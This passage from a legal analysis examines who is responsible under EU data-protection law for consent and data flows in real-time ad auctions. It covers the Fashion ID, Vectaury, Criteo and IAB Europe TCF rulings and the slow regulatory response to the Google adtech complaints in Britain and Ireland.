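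The Court divided the events into separate processing operations and asked who had decided the purposes and means of each. Fashion ID had installed the "Like" button knowing what it did, and the transfer would not have happened without it. Fashion ID gained free publicity for its products when someone clicked "Like", and Facebook gained data for its own commercial use. The two companies were therefore joint controllers for collecting the data and transmitting it to Facebook. Fashion ID was not a controller for what Facebook did next, because it had no say in that. The Court added that joint controllers need not share responsibility equally, and that a company can be a controller without having access to the data.

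The CJEU applied the same division to consent. The site must obtain consent, because the visit to the site triggers the transfer and consent has to come first, but only for the operations the site helps to control. The same limit applies to the information it must give visitors. This addressed the referring German court's worry that a duty to explain everything would in practice ban outside code, since a shop cannot explain what Facebook will do with the data if it does not know.

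Both judgments interpreted the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR kept essentially the same definition of a controller. Under these judgments, Harbour News is responsible for collecting Ana's data and sending it to Slotline, but not for the profile that Pinebid builds afterwards. It is less clear who is responsible for the step in between, when Midmarket sends the data to three DSPs. Harbour News knew that an auction needs bidders and earned money from the auction, although it did not choose each DSP. This resembles the Court's reasons for holding Fashion ID responsible.

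This split is fair to the newspaper but creates a difficulty for everyone else. Harbour News can ask Ana for consent, but it only has to ask about its own part. Larkbid needs her consent for its profiling and has no page on which to ask her. The TCF handles this by having the site's CMP ask for all the vendors at once. The French regulator's cases concern companies that relied on this kind of arrangement.

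### Vectaury and the clause in the contract

Vectaury was a small French company that bought advertising space in mobile apps. Inspectors from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, visited it in April 2018 and found data on 67.6 million people from bid requests sent by 32,708 apps, according to Brave's *French regulator shows deep flaws in IAB’s consent framework and RTB*. Brave, a browser company, had complained to regulators about the auctions. *Mobile Apps, Geo-tracking, Advertising and Consent* (2019) gives a lower figure of more than 42 million advertising identifiers. According to Fieldfisher's *Targeted advertising targeted by the French DPA*, Vectaury also kept the data to enrich its own database. Pinebid does the same in Ana's case.

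Vectaury claimed that people had consented. It had designed a TCF pop-up for its partners, but the CNIL found that the text was vague, the options were switched on in advance, and users could press "accept" on a first screen that did not name the companies receiving their data. For data from the auctions, Vectaury relied on other companies' contractual promises to collect consent. The CNIL replied that a contract clause could not satisfy Article 7, which required Vectaury to be able to show that consent was valid for all the data it was using.

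The clause proves only that someone promised to ask Ana for her consent, not that they asked, that the request was clear or that she said yes. If they broke the promise, Vectaury might have a claim against them for breach of contract, but Ana would still not have consented.

In a notice dated 30 October 2018, the CNIL ordered Vectaury to obtain valid consent and delete the data gathered without it, but did not fine the company. Vectaury had three months to comply before facing sanctions, as IAB Europe's chief executive wrote in The Drum (2018). The CNIL had opened similar cases against three other French companies, Fidzup, Singlespot and Teemo, and closed them once the companies introduced a consent window.

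IAB Europe (2018) responded to the decision by arguing that Vectaury had broken the TCF's rules as well as the law, and that following the rules would have avoided some of the worst faults. It accepted that some of its standard descriptions of purposes needed rewriting and that contracts do not prove consent. It concluded from the latter that technology companies needed a common framework whose signals they could trust, because thousands of them could not each inspect millions of sites and apps.

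### Criteo and the duty to check

Criteo is a much larger French company, best known for showing people ads for products they have already looked at. When someone opens a partner's site, Criteo places a cookie on their device and assigns them a number, which it uses to recognise them elsewhere and bid for ad slots. Privacy International and noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained about Criteo in 2018.

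Criteo's contracts made its partners responsible for collecting consent. *Summary Final Decision Art 60* (2023), published by the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, explains why the CNIL did not accept this as a defence. Criteo and its partners were joint controllers, each with its own obligations. The partners were responsible for placing and reading the cookie on the visitor's device, while Criteo was responsible for what it did with the data afterwards and needed proof of consent, which it could not produce. The CNIL also found that some partner sites had not obtained valid consent. On some, Criteo's cookie appeared even after the visitor had expressly refused, according to the law firm Freshfields.

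The CNIL also found that when people asked Criteo to erase their data, it stopped showing them personalised advertisements but kept the data. When people asked for a copy of their data, Criteo did not give them all of it. Its agreements with partners did not assign several duties, such as reporting data breaches. On 15 June 2023 the CNIL fined Criteo €40 million for all the infringements, down from a proposed €60 million.

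Criteo appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which upheld the full fine on 4 March 2026, more than seven years after the complaints. According to PPC Land's *France's top court upholds Criteo's €40M GDPR fine* (2026), the court held that a controller must be able to prove valid consent at any time, even if somebody else collected it.

Criteo had also argued that its numbers were not personal data because it could not connect them to names. The court disagreed. Criteo linked each number to an IP address, a location and a long record of browsing and purchases, so the court found that at least some of the people could be identified without disproportionate effort. Peter Craddock, a data lawyer, objected that the court justified the size of the fine by citing all 370 million identifiers without establishing how many related to identifiable people. He suggested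 testing a random sample. His objection has some force against the amount of the fine, but it does not affect the ruling on proof, because Criteo lacked evidence of consent even for the identifiable people.

The investigation also gives some idea of what would satisfy a regulator. From 2020, Criteo scanned its partners' sites, ended a contract with one that did not comply, and began requiring partners to supply proof of consent. The CNIL accepted that these steps had gradually brought Criteo into line with Article 7(1), and did not require it to watch every click. This suggests that a TC String could form part of Larkbid's proof if Larkbid also had evidence of what the pop-up looked like and regular tests showing that the CMP recorded choices correctly.

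These measures weaken IAB Europe's claim that checking is unfeasible, at least for a company like Criteo, which had contracts with the sites it had to check. A DSP that receives bid requests through exchanges has a harder task, because it may get data from tens of thousands of apps without a contract with any of them. It would have to test the apps itself or rely on an exchange to do so.

### Could any framework make consent valid?

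Better checks would show whether Ana clicked "accept", but not whether her click could amount to informed consent to an auction. Veale and colleagues argue that it cannot unless the auctions change fundamentally. They were responding to the Belgian regulator's 2022 decision against IAB Europe, which ordered improvements to the TCF that they consider impossible to deliver.

Part of their argument is that no one can know exactly how companies will use a person's data when the pop-up appears. Informed consent requires a description of that use, but bidders and data brokers combine data opportunistically, depending on what they already hold about a person and what might help them win. Harbour News cannot know before the auction that Oakbid will match Ana with a broker's list of likely car buyers. It could describe the possibilities only in terms so broad that they would tell her little.

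The number of companies is another problem. An open auction lets any registered vendor take part, so websites ask people about all of them in advance. An earlier study by Nouwens, one of the three authors, found a median of 315 vendors in pop-ups on British websites. An average adult would need more than half an hour to read the descriptions, even without opening the linked privacy policies. The Belgian regulator wanted more detail about each vendor, which would make the text even longer.

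Withdrawing consent causes the most difficulty, though the GDPR requires it to be as easy as giving consent. If Ana changes her mind, the CMP writes a new string, and Midmarket should stop sending her data to Larkbid. Because Larkbid then receives nothing more about her, it doesn't learn that she has withdrawn, and it keeps the profile it already has. To tell every vendor, someone would have to identify Ana to all of them again, which is the kind of tracking she wanted to stop. Vendors also leave the register, and IAB Europe may remove one for breaking the rules, so the worst offenders may be the hardest for her to reach.

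IAB Europe's 2018 statement predates this argument, but it suggests a reply. On this view, consent always involves a compromise between detail and readability, and most failures come from poor pop-ups, which better rules and enforcement can correct. IAB Europe's later changes to the TCF follow the same approach. An earlier revision closed a loophole that had let vendors use legitimate interest to get around refusals, and version 2.3 lets vendors see whether a pop-up listed them. According to *TCF 2025 Wrapped & What’s Coming Up for the Year Ahead* (2026), IAB Europe now also audits participants and publishes an annual report on the results.

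These reforms address complaints about careless pop-ups better than they address the criticisms made by Veale and colleagues. Audits of live websites cannot reveal what companies send one another between servers, where most of the auction takes place. IAB Europe would also be auditing its own members.

"Impossible" is still too strong for some of these problems. The TCF lets publishers choose their vendors, so Harbour News could invite ten bidders instead of several hundred and describe each one properly. Veale and colleagues doubt that smaller groups would work, partly because a changing group would make it hard to withdraw consent from earlier recipients. A fixed list of ten would mostly avoid this, since Ana would find the same names on her next visit. Withdrawal is also easier than they suggest if the notice goes only to companies that already hold her data. Midmarket could send Larkbid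 its own number for Ana once more, with an instruction to delete the profile. This would use her identifier again, but leaving the profile in place seems worse.

Unforeseeable use is harder to fix. Even ten bidders could not describe in advance every way they might combine the data with brokers' data, so Harbour News would also have to forbid such combinations and find a way to check compliance. *Adtech and Realtime Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) more cautiously calls compliance with the GDPR's transparency rules "extremely difficult", which fits the evidence better. A publisher might obtain valid consent for a small auction with known bidders and strict limits on reuse, but it would have to give up the open market that real-time bidding was designed to provide.

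## Is the body that writes the industry's rules responsible for what follows?

Harbour News, its CMP and Larkbid all handle Ana's choices under rules written by IAB Europe, a non-profit association in Brussels whose members include publishers, ad companies and national trade bodies. IAB Europe does not run auctions or show pop-ups, and it has never dealt with Ana. If its rules produce worthless consent, a regulator can pursue thousands of websites and vendors one at a time, or pursue the association.

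In 2019, the Belgian Data Protection Authority received complaints about the TCF from Belgium, Ireland, Poland and the Netherlands. It led the case against IAB Europe because the association's only registered office is in Belgium. The final judgment on what IAB Europe is responsible for came only in 2025, and the authority and IAB Europe have still not settled what the association must change.

### The decision of February 2022

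On 2 February 2022 the authority held that IAB Europe was a controller of TC Strings, together with the publishers, CMPs and vendors that use them. The Belgian Market Court (2025), the section of the Brussels Court of Appeal that heard the appeal, sets out the authority's reasons. The authority found that the TCF had a decisive role in collecting and spreading people's choices, whether or not IAB Europe came into contact with them. It also found that IAB Europe had defined the purpose of the strings. Officially, they recorded choices in a standard form, but the authority thought their real purpose was to enable the sale of advertising space. The authority also found that IAB Europe had fixed the essential means of processing, such as how a CMP writes a string, who may read it and how long companies keep it.

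The authority also held IAB Europe jointly responsible for "related" processing beyond the string, which could include much of the auction. Because IAB Europe had built the TCF to let vendors go on to use people's data, the authority treated IAB Europe's rules and the vendors' choices as "convergent decisions".

The authority found that IAB Europe had no legal basis for the strings, gave people too little information and did not protect the strings against falsification. IAB Europe also lacked internal safeguards that the GDPR requires of a large controller, including an impact assessment and a data protection officer. The authority fined it €250,000 and gave it two months to submit an action plan. Once the authority approved the plan, IAB Europe would have six months to carry it out, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay. The other European data protection authorities concerned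 endorsed the decision.

IAB Europe appealed in March 2022. It argued that it had only published a standard, that it had no access to the strings, and that a string was not personal data in its hands because it could not trace one to a person. Its chief executive, Townsend Feehan, suggested in a 2022 Digiday interview, *‘It was surprising’*, that the authority had first decided to take enforcement action and then needed to find that IAB Europe was a controller.

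In an interim judgment on 7 September 2022, the Market Court found fault with the authority's procedure. The authority had taken up further allegations from the complainants after the hearing without investigating them properly. It had not made clear which facts showed that a TC String is personal data, or explained why it was the lead authority. The court postponed its decision on the consequences of these faults and asked the CJEU whether a TC String is personal data and whether IAB Europe is a controller.

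### How an association can control data it does not hold

The CJEU answered this question on 7 March 2024, in case C-604/22, beginning with the TC String. Ana's string records her preferences, and a company can link it to her laptop's IP address, which the CMP's server receives when the pop-up loads. The string is therefore information about an identifiable person. This holds even though IAB Europe could not make the link without help, because its members had to give it, on request, the information that would let it identify users.

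To decide whether IAB Europe had control, the Court asked whether it influenced the processing for its own purposes and so determined, with its members, why and how the processing took place. The TCF is meant to bring the auctions into line with the GDPR, which promotes the trade in advertising space. IAB Europe represents that trade, so it had its own interest in the strings. It also influenced how the processing took place, because its specifications laid down how CMPs record a choice, what the string contains and how companies store and share it. IAB Europe could suspend a participant that broke the rules, and a suspended participant could no longer rely on the TCF to show compliance.

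IAB Europe is more than the author of a technical document because it can exclude companies from the TCF. Companies can alter a published format for recording consent if they dislike it, but a CMP that altered the TC String would have to leave the TCF, and its publishers would then struggle to sell to vendors that expect the string. As in *Fashion ID*, a company did not need access to the data to be a controller.

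The Court also limited this responsibility to particular operations, again following *Fashion ID*. It distinguished recording preferences in a TC String from what companies later do based on those preferences, such as passing data to third parties or showing personalised advertisements. IAB Europe would be responsible for these later operations only if a court established that it had influenced their purposes and how companies carried them out.

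### What the Market Court found in the rulebook

The CJEU left the facts to the Belgian Market Court, which gave its final judgment on 14 May 2025. Much of the evidence came from IAB Europe's own documents. Its policies required each CMP to keep records of consent and show them to IAB Europe on request. Vendors had to supply any information IAB Europe reasonably requested to check their compliance, and it could expel those that broke the rules wilfully or severely. In its published FAQ, IAB Europe described itself as the body that manages the TCF.

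IAB Europe had come close to handling the data itself in one respect. Version 2.0 let sites share a single "global" consent cookie, which CMPs read and updated through consensu.org, a domain that IAB Europe registered and managed. The court considered this clearly processing but did not base its conclusion on it. Even without the shared cookie, CMPs collected choices, arranged them in strings and made them available to participants because IAB Europe's rules required it. The complainants had also submitted formal records, mostly made by bailiffs or a notary, of what happened when they used websites.

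IAB Europe replied that nobody has to join the TCF. The court accepted this but pointed out that those who join must process the data as the rules prescribe. It also found that competing companies could share a purpose with their trade body, since all of them wanted a structured record of users' choices so that digital advertising could continue.

The court made one weaker argument, that "controller" needed a broad reading in this case because only IAB Europe, as manager of the TCF, could correct the problems the authority had found. This comes close to what Feehan had complained about, since it infers a duty from the need for a remedy. The ability to repair a system can be a good reason to hold someone responsible for it, but the GDPR defines a controller as whoever decides the purposes and means of processing. The court had ample evidence on who decided them and did not need this argument.

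The judgment shows how hard it is to be a controller for a body that never meets the people concerned. IAB Europe needed a legal basis for every string, including the one a CMP creates when Ana refuses everything. It had never asked for her consent to this, and the court thought that was worse for people who had declined to share anything. Feehan told AdExchanger's *The Legality Of RTB In Europe Has Been Settled* that IAB Europe would now have to appear in pop-ups among the companies asking for permission. That would work badly for refusals, since Ana would have to consent to the storage of a record of her refusal. Legitimate interest seems a better legal basis for such a record. The court rejected it largely because IAB Europe had not shown how it had weighed its interests against those of users, so a better-documented attempt might succeed.

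On security, IAB Europe pointed out that it tested CMPs' software before admitting them. The court considered this insufficient because a single test before admission cannot reveal that somebody later falsified an individual string. The court also took IAB Europe's rules against falsification as evidence that it knew of the risk. As a controller, IAB Europe then had to prove that its protection worked.

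The court treated IAB Europe and the participants as equally responsible because they had not produced the agreement on duties that Article 26 requires. It added that all of them were large or significant processors of data. That description fits Google and Microsoft, which both had seats on IAB Europe's board, better than it fits a regional newspaper like Harbour News.

### Why this responsibility stopped short of the auction

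The Belgian Market Court then considered whether IAB Europe also influenced processing under OpenRTB, and found that the authority had contradicted itself. In one passage of its 2022 decision, the authority held IAB Europe jointly responsible for processing related to the strings. Elsewhere it said that IAB Europe played a central role in OpenRTB but was not a controller there. Its own inspectors had reported that IAB Europe was not a controller for operations entirely under OpenRTB. The complainants had limited their case to the TCF, and none of the documents before the court showed that IAB Europe controlled the auction data.

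The authority's best argument was that the TCF has no reason to exist apart from OpenRTB. IAB Europe had repeatedly said that it created the TCF to bring OpenRTB processing into line with the law. That explains why IAB Europe wrote rules about consent, but it isn't evidence that IAB Europe made decisions about bid requests. IAB Europe pointed out that vendors can take part in OpenRTB auctions without joining the TCF, and the authority accepted that publishers may use the TCF for purposes other than OpenRTB.

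To reach a different result, the authority would have needed evidence that IAB Europe helped decide what bid requests contain, who receives them or what bidders do with them. A TCF rule requiring Midmarket to include Ana's location would have been such evidence. So would records showing that IAB Europe had told DSPs how long to keep requests from auctions they lost, or had threatened to expel DSPs that did not build profiles in a certain way.

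The TCF's list of purposes offered some support for the authority's view. A vendor that asks for consent through the TCF must choose from purposes defined by IAB Europe, including building an advertising profile, so IAB Europe arguably helps to determine why Larkbid uses Ana's data. The court relied on the list when it held that IAB Europe controlled the strings, but did not discuss whether the list also shaped what vendors did later. Its influence there is probably weak, because IAB Europe supplies only the wording in which Larkbid describes its purpose, while Larkbid decides whether to profile Ana, with what data and for which clients.

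The boundary is still awkward, because Midmarket's bid request contains both Ana's TC String and the address of the article on depression. The Market Court included distributing the strings among the operations for which IAB Europe is responsible, so IAB Europe is a joint controller for one field of the request and apparently has no responsibility for the rest. The CJEU had referred more narrowly to storing preferences in a string, and neither court examined a bid request field by field.

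### What the court annulled and what it upheld

The Market Court had "full jurisdiction", so it could examine the facts and replace the authority's conclusions with its own, rather than only approve or strike down the decision. It annulled parts of the decision for poor investigation and reasoning, then reached the same conclusions itself.

| Part of the 2022 decision | Result on 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|
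| TC Strings are personal data | Annulled because the authority had not investigated properly; the court then reached the same conclusion |
| The Belgian authority is the lead authority | Annulled because the authority gave too little reasoning; the court then reached the same conclusion |
| IAB Europe is a joint controller for TC Strings | Upheld |
| IAB Europe is a joint controller for processing entirely under OpenRTB | Rejected |
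| IAB Europe infringed the GDPR | Upheld for processing within the TCF |
| Fine of €250,000 | Upheld in full |
| Orders to change the TCF | Upheld so far as they concern processing within the TCF |

IAB Europe had asked for a lower fine, arguing that five of the six infringements depended on its supposed responsibility for later processing. The court left the amount unchanged. The authority had stated in 2022 that the fine concerned only the TCF and the string, so giving IAB Europe a narrower role was not an obvious reason to reduce it.

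The court reviewed version 2.0 of the TCF and said it had no jurisdiction over version 2.2, which IAB Europe released in May 2023. Versions 2.3 and 2.4 came later. DLA Piper says the ruling also covers version 1.0, and Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* says it also covers version 1.1, but of these three versions the judgment mentions only 2.0.

Both sides announced a victory. IAB Europe (2025) headed its statement with the court's confirmation of its "limited role" and emphasised the annulment. It was right about OpenRTB but gained little from the annulment, because the court restored nearly everything it had annulled and ordered IAB Europe to pay costs as the party that had mostly lost. Feehan went further in the AdExchanger interview, saying of the TCF, "It's legal," but the court found that version 2.0 had broken a dozen articles of the GDPR and did not examine the version in use.

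The complainants also overstated their success. MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025) quotes one of them, Johnny Ryan of the ICCL, as saying the judgment shows that the consent system used by Google, Amazon and others "deceives hundreds of millions of Europeans". The court did hold that IAB Europe had failed to inform people, but its ruling concerned a version of the system that had gone out of use in November 2023. It made no finding against Google or Amazon, and DLA Piper notes that national authorities must still decide case by case whether a company using the TCF has broken the law.

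It is also unclear how far the judgment supports Ryan on consent itself. The 2022 decision held that neither consent nor legitimate interest, as the TCF then presented them, could justify what vendors did with the data. The Market Court confirmed the infringements as the authority had described them, except those that depended on control of OpenRTB processing, but its own analysis of legal basis discusses only the strings. A claimant could argue that the criticism of the consent vendors relied on survived, though a vendor could reply that the court never decided the point.

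The Belgian DPA's own announcement, *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), reflects the judgment more accurately than either of these. It claims that the court supported the authority on the string and the fine, but it also reports that the court annulled the authority's decision and ruled against it on OpenRTB.

Whether IAB Europe would still be a joint controller under the current version depends on its present powers. Digiday reported that the finding on personal data was based on a clause in older versions that IAB Europe has since revised. The revision may help IAB Europe less than it hopes, because the CJEU did not require that IAB Europe be able to identify anyone without outside help. Its power over the means of processing has not obviously shrunk. In July 2026, IAB Europe's *TCF Policies v5.0.b and Specifications v2.4* (2026) gave CMPs until 23 October to add new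 disclosures on websites, and until 23 February 2027 to add them in mobile apps and on connected televisions.

### The action plan

The Belgian data protection authority was already settling what IAB Europe had to change while the courts were still deciding what it was responsible for. IAB Europe submitted its action plan on 1 April 2022, and the authority approved every point on 11 January 2023. AdExchanger's *IAB Europe Wins Belgian DPA Approval* reported at the time that the CJEU had yet to decide whether IAB Europe was a joint controller.

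Both sides appealed against the approval, the complainants on 6 February 2023 and IAB Europe four days later, according to the Belgian Market Court's interim judgment, *Tussenarrest van 6 september 2023 van het Marktenhof* (2023). The complainants argued that the authority should have involved them. IAB Europe objected to changes that went beyond its own responsibilities. The authority agreed to suspend the six-month deadline until the appeal was over.

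On 7 January 2026 the Market Court annulled the authority's approval of the plan. According to IAB Europe (2026), it did so because several measures assumed that IAB Europe was responsible for later processing, an assumption the court had rejected in May 2025, and because the authority had approved the plan without first letting IAB Europe comment. The court also dismissed the complainants' appeal. The judgment concerned only the approval, so the fine and the findings of infringement still stand.

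The Belgian DPA must now make a new decision limited to the strings. It had apparently not done so by late October 2026, when its news list included no such decision. Some of the original orders will be easy to keep, such as those to protect the strings from falsification and to appoint a data protection officer. The order to stop vendors relying on legitimate interest is harder to justify, because it concerns the vendors' grounds for using data in their own operations.

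In practice IAB Europe has already made that change. PPC Land's *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win* lists several parts of the plan that IAB Europe carried out voluntarily in version 2.2. Vendors now need consent to personalise advertising and content, pop-ups use plainer descriptions, and publishers and CMPs have more specific duties to help people withdraw consent. IAB Europe also abandoned the global cookie.

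The authority had reason not to wait for the CJEU, because a pause would have left version 2.0 unchanged for at least another year. But approving the plan early did not give it an enforceable order. The pressure of the case may have contributed to the improvements in version 2.2, but IAB Europe made them voluntarily, so the authority cannot currently use the plan to stop IAB Europe from reversing them.

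### Responsibility for one operation at a time

The courts' method keeps a party's duties in proportion to its power. Suppose IAB Europe were a joint controller of the profile that Pinebid builds from Ana's bid request. It would have to tell her about a profile it had never seen and give her a copy if she asked. If Pinebid refused to cooperate, IAB Europe could expel it from the TCF, but Pinebid would still have the profile. The authority faced a milder form of this problem in 2022, when it decided that it could not order IAB Europe to delete all existing TC Strings, because IAB Europe had no technical control over strings already on people's devices.

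A wider rule could also discourage useful standards. Feehan told AdExchanger that responsibility for the strings was manageable, but that the prospect of responsibility for every purpose had been frightening. A trade body facing that wider responsibility might stop writing consent rules and leave each company to invent its own, which would make Ana's choices even harder to pass on.

But the narrower rule also gives a body a reason to police its standard less strictly. IAB Europe became a controller partly because it made its specifications binding and could exclude those who ignored them. IAB Tech Lab leaves legal compliance to the users of OpenRTB. According to the American trade body IAB, the 2022 decision described IAB Tech Lab as merely the provider of OpenRTB and not a controller of the data that passes through it. IAB Tech Lab, which designed the message carrying Ana's data, therefore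 has fewer duties under the GDPR than IAB Europe, which tried to regulate her consent. The more IAB Europe does to restrain vendors, the more evidence there is that it influences their processing. Its ban on legitimate interest in version 2.2 is an example, although choosing a legal basis is not quite the same as deciding what to do with the data. So far IAB Europe has not relaxed its enforcement, presumably because a consent standard without enforcement would be worth little to its members.

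A larger difficulty is that the operations harm Ana in combination. Each operation, from Harbour News collecting her data to Pinebid storing it, has at least one controller, but the system's design, in which every bidder receives the data before the exchange chooses a winner, has none. An authority could order Midmarket to send less data, but Midmarket would lose business to rival exchanges, which could carry on as before. Changing OpenRTB could affect every exchange at once, but the body that can change it is not a controller.

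The law might still apply to such a body in two ways. The CJEU noted that its ruling did not affect civil liability under national law, so someone harmed might have a claim against an organisation that is not a controller. Legislators could also impose duties directly on those who design advertising standards. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026), published in October, identifies gaps in EU law that, if filled, could improve transparency and give users more control.

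Until then, an authority that wants to change the auction has to act against the companies that run it. Google is the largest, and the Belgian inspectors had already noted that its system for auction buyers, Authorized Buyers, was a matter for the Irish regulator.

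## Why did the British and Irish regulators take so long?

The Irish regulator first heard about Google's auctions on 12 September 2018, when three people filed complaints in Ireland and Britain. Brave's *Regulatory complaint concerning massive, web-wide data breach by Google* (2018) names them as Johnny Ryan, then at Brave; Jim Killock, who ran the campaign organisation Open Rights Group; and Michael Veale of University College London. Two years later the British regulator closed the complaint without penalising any company. The Irish regulator has yet to announce a decision.

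The complaint was mainly about security and only secondarily about consent. Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR requires "appropriate security" for personal data, including protection against unauthorised or unlawful use. *Grounds of Complaint to the Data Protection Commissioner* (Ryan, 2018) argues that a company that broadcasts bid requests cannot provide this, because it has no control over the data after sending it. If this is right, Midmarket breaks the rule when it sends Ana's bid request to three DSPs, even if she agreed to personalised advertising and even if Pinebid never misuses its copy. A regulator could then examine the sender's safeguards without having to trace the data to Pinebid or decide who shares responsibility for Pinebid's profile.

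In 2018 those safeguards were mostly promises. Google's rules prohibited losing bidders from using the data to profile people or combining it with data from elsewhere, but let them keep most of it for up to 18 months to forecast the supply of advertising space. Ryan objected that Google relied on the bidders themselves to report breaches. He also pointed out that the TCF's rules allowed, but did not require, a CMP to stop working with a vendor it believed was breaking the law.

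The argument goes too far if it means that any loss of control is a breach. A company that lawfully gives data to another controller always loses some control, and the GDPR requires appropriate security, not perfect security. The argument is stronger when it is about scale. A contract may be enough for one known recipient that the sender can inspect, but it is hardly enough for hundreds that the sender can't inspect. A regulator could have tested this by asking Google how many of its bidders it had audited and what it had found.

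### Britain: a warning, a pause and a closed complaint

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, accepted much of the complaint within nine months. Its *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (June 2019) found that one visit to a website could expose a person's data to hundreds of organisations. Bid requests had fields for sensitive information, such as health, which companies may not use for this purpose without explicit consent. Many companies had apparently not done the risk assessments the GDPR requires. The ICO also thought relying on contracts to protect this kind of data among so many intermediaries was inappropriate, a view close to Ryan's argument about security.

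Some companies could not tell people who would receive their data because the companies themselves did not know. According to JD Supra's *Adtech and Real Time Bidding in the Regulatory Crosshairs*, the ICO acknowledged the difficulty but insisted that the duty to inform people still applied. In a survey of 2,300 people that the ICO had commissioned, 63 percent found it acceptable for advertisements to fund free content, but only 36 percent did after an explanation of how the auctions work.

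The ICO wrote that it did not expect the industry to solve these problems without intervention, but it gave companies time to adjust and planned another review six months later. It explained that the market was extremely complex, with many technologies and companies, and that it had more to learn. Some industry initiatives might gain support after its warning. It was also worried about small publishers, many of which were financially vulnerable.

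Concern for publishers was a good reason not to shut down the auctions overnight, since Harbour News might have lost much of its income, but it was a weaker reason to leave the most sensitive fields in the bid request. The ICO planned to consult IAB Europe and Google about which such fields were excessive, and "possibly agree (or mandate)" a new format. This was promising because it addressed the design of the auction, for which no single company is responsible.

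In May 2020 the ICO paused the investigation, saying it did not want to put undue pressure on any industry during the pandemic. It resumed in January 2021 and promised audits and formal notices to particular companies. That November it published an opinion on what it expected from new advertising systems. From 2023 it pressed Britain's most visited websites to make advertising cookies as easy to refuse as to accept. That may improve the pop-up on a site like Harbour News, but it does not limit what Midmarket sends to bidders. The pandemic accounts for about eight months of the delay. Most of the rest followed from the ICO's decision to persuade a whole industry before acting against any one company.

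The ICO had closed Killock and Veale's complaint in autumn 2020, while the investigation was still on hold. They went to the Upper Tribunal and lost in November 2021. The tribunal held that it could order the ICO to make progress with a complaint, but could not review whether the ICO had reached the right outcome. Since the ICO had already given them an outcome, the tribunal could do little for them, even though the ICO had found serious problems.

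### Ireland: the Google inquiry

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took a narrower approach. In May 2019 it opened an inquiry into whether Google's Irish company broke the GDPR when it processed personal data through its ad exchange. AdExchanger's *Irish Regulators Begin Investigating Google For GDPR Infringement* notes that the original complaint had also named IAB Europe and other ad companies. The DPC opened the inquiry on its own initiative, so it could set the scope. It put Ryan's complaint on hold until the inquiry ended.

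Ryan, who had moved to the ICCL, sent the DPC a new submission exactly two years after the first. Brennan's *Your browsing behaviour informs targeted advertising* reports that he called the auctions "the biggest data breach ever recorded" in it. Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, replied that the DPC had recently sent "the concerned party" extensive updates, according to IAPP's *ICCL resubmits complaint on Irish DPC's handling of adtech case*.

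Ryan then sued the DPC for failing to investigate his complaint within a reasonable time. He was concerned that the DPC's own inquiry did not cover the issues he had raised. According to Echo Live's *Court dismisses academic's challenge against DPC over investigation into Google complaint*, the DPC denied any delay and argued that completing its inquiry first would ultimately make handling the complaint faster and more effective. The High Court ruled against Ryan in 2023. ICCL's *Statement on High Court decision* (2023) objected that the DPC had put off the investigation for five years while the breach continued. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2024, finding the DPC's choice "proportionate, and well within the margin of appreciation" that regulators have.

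The courts decided that the DPC could choose which investigation to do first, but they did not decide that it was working fast enough. Holding one inquiry can avoid duplicated work, but Ryan's complaint had to wait for an inquiry with no deadline. The DPC may not have needed a separate inquiry to make broad orders. In a case brought by Meta, the High Court ruled in May 2026 that the DPC can make orders about a company's general practices after investigating one person's complaint (*Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine*, The Irish Times, 2026). The DPC could not have been sure of this in 2019, and Meta's lawsuit shows that a company was prepared to contest it.

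In November 2025 Dale Sunderland, one of the three commissioners, said he expected preliminary conclusions in the first quarter of 2026 (Newman, 2025, *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says*). A month earlier, an official had said the case differed from an investigation of a data broker because Google's auction does not disclose precise locations. Newman (2025), in *Irish Google adtech case differs from smartphone data probe, official says*, adds that bidders apparently learn only which city a person is in. This would do little to protect Ana, because the web address of an article revealed her condition.

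By early December 2026, seven and a half years into the inquiry, the DPC had apparently announced neither the preliminary conclusions nor a decision. Google may already have a draft, because the DPC shows a company its provisional findings before adopting them. Google would still be entitled to respond, and the DPC would then have to show a draft to other European authorities.

### One lead regulator for each company

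The GDPR gives each company that operates across the EU a lead regulator, normally the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. The Irish regulator leads for Google, Meta, TikTok and X. By May 2019 campaigners had taken the auction complaint to several other EU countries, but the Irish regulator remained responsible for the part about Google's exchange.

The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision. Under Article 60, it sends the draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it accepts an objection, it revises the draft, and the other authorities have two more weeks to object. If it rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB under Article 65. The EDPB normally has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in complex cases. If it has not decided by then, it has two more weeks to decide by a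 simple majority. The lead authority then has a month to adopt the final decision.

Together these periods come to about five months. Preparing a dispute for the board can add more time, but this stage cannot account for most of a seven-year inquiry. The Google auction case had not even reached it by November 2025. The GDPR sets no deadline for the earlier stage, in which the lead authority gathers evidence and writes its draft. An EU regulation adopted in November 2025 sets one, generally 15 months with up to 12 more for complex cases, but does not apply until 2027.

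The lead system can also cause delay when authorities disagree about what to investigate. In December 2022 the EDPB told the DPC to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data. The DPC went to court, arguing that the board had no power to order this, and lost in January 2025, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025*. The ruling may affect the auction inquiry, because if the DPC's draft omits Ryan's security argument, another authority could object and the board could order the DPC to investigate it.

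The larger problem with the system is that so many cases depend on one regulator, the DPC. If it is slow, the other authorities mostly have to wait. The Belgian authority worked under the same rules and decided its case against IAB Europe, which involved far more companies, in about three years.

### A comparison without the auction

Another case against Google, which the DPC finished in September 2026, offers a way to test whether the number of companies in the auction explains the delay. The Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over three features that handle location data: Web & App Activity, Location History and Location Accuracy. Google controlled all three, so the DPC did not have to follow data through a chain of bidders. Among other things, the DPC found that Google had kept location data from two of them for too long and could not show that its processing for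 the third was lawful, fair and transparent.

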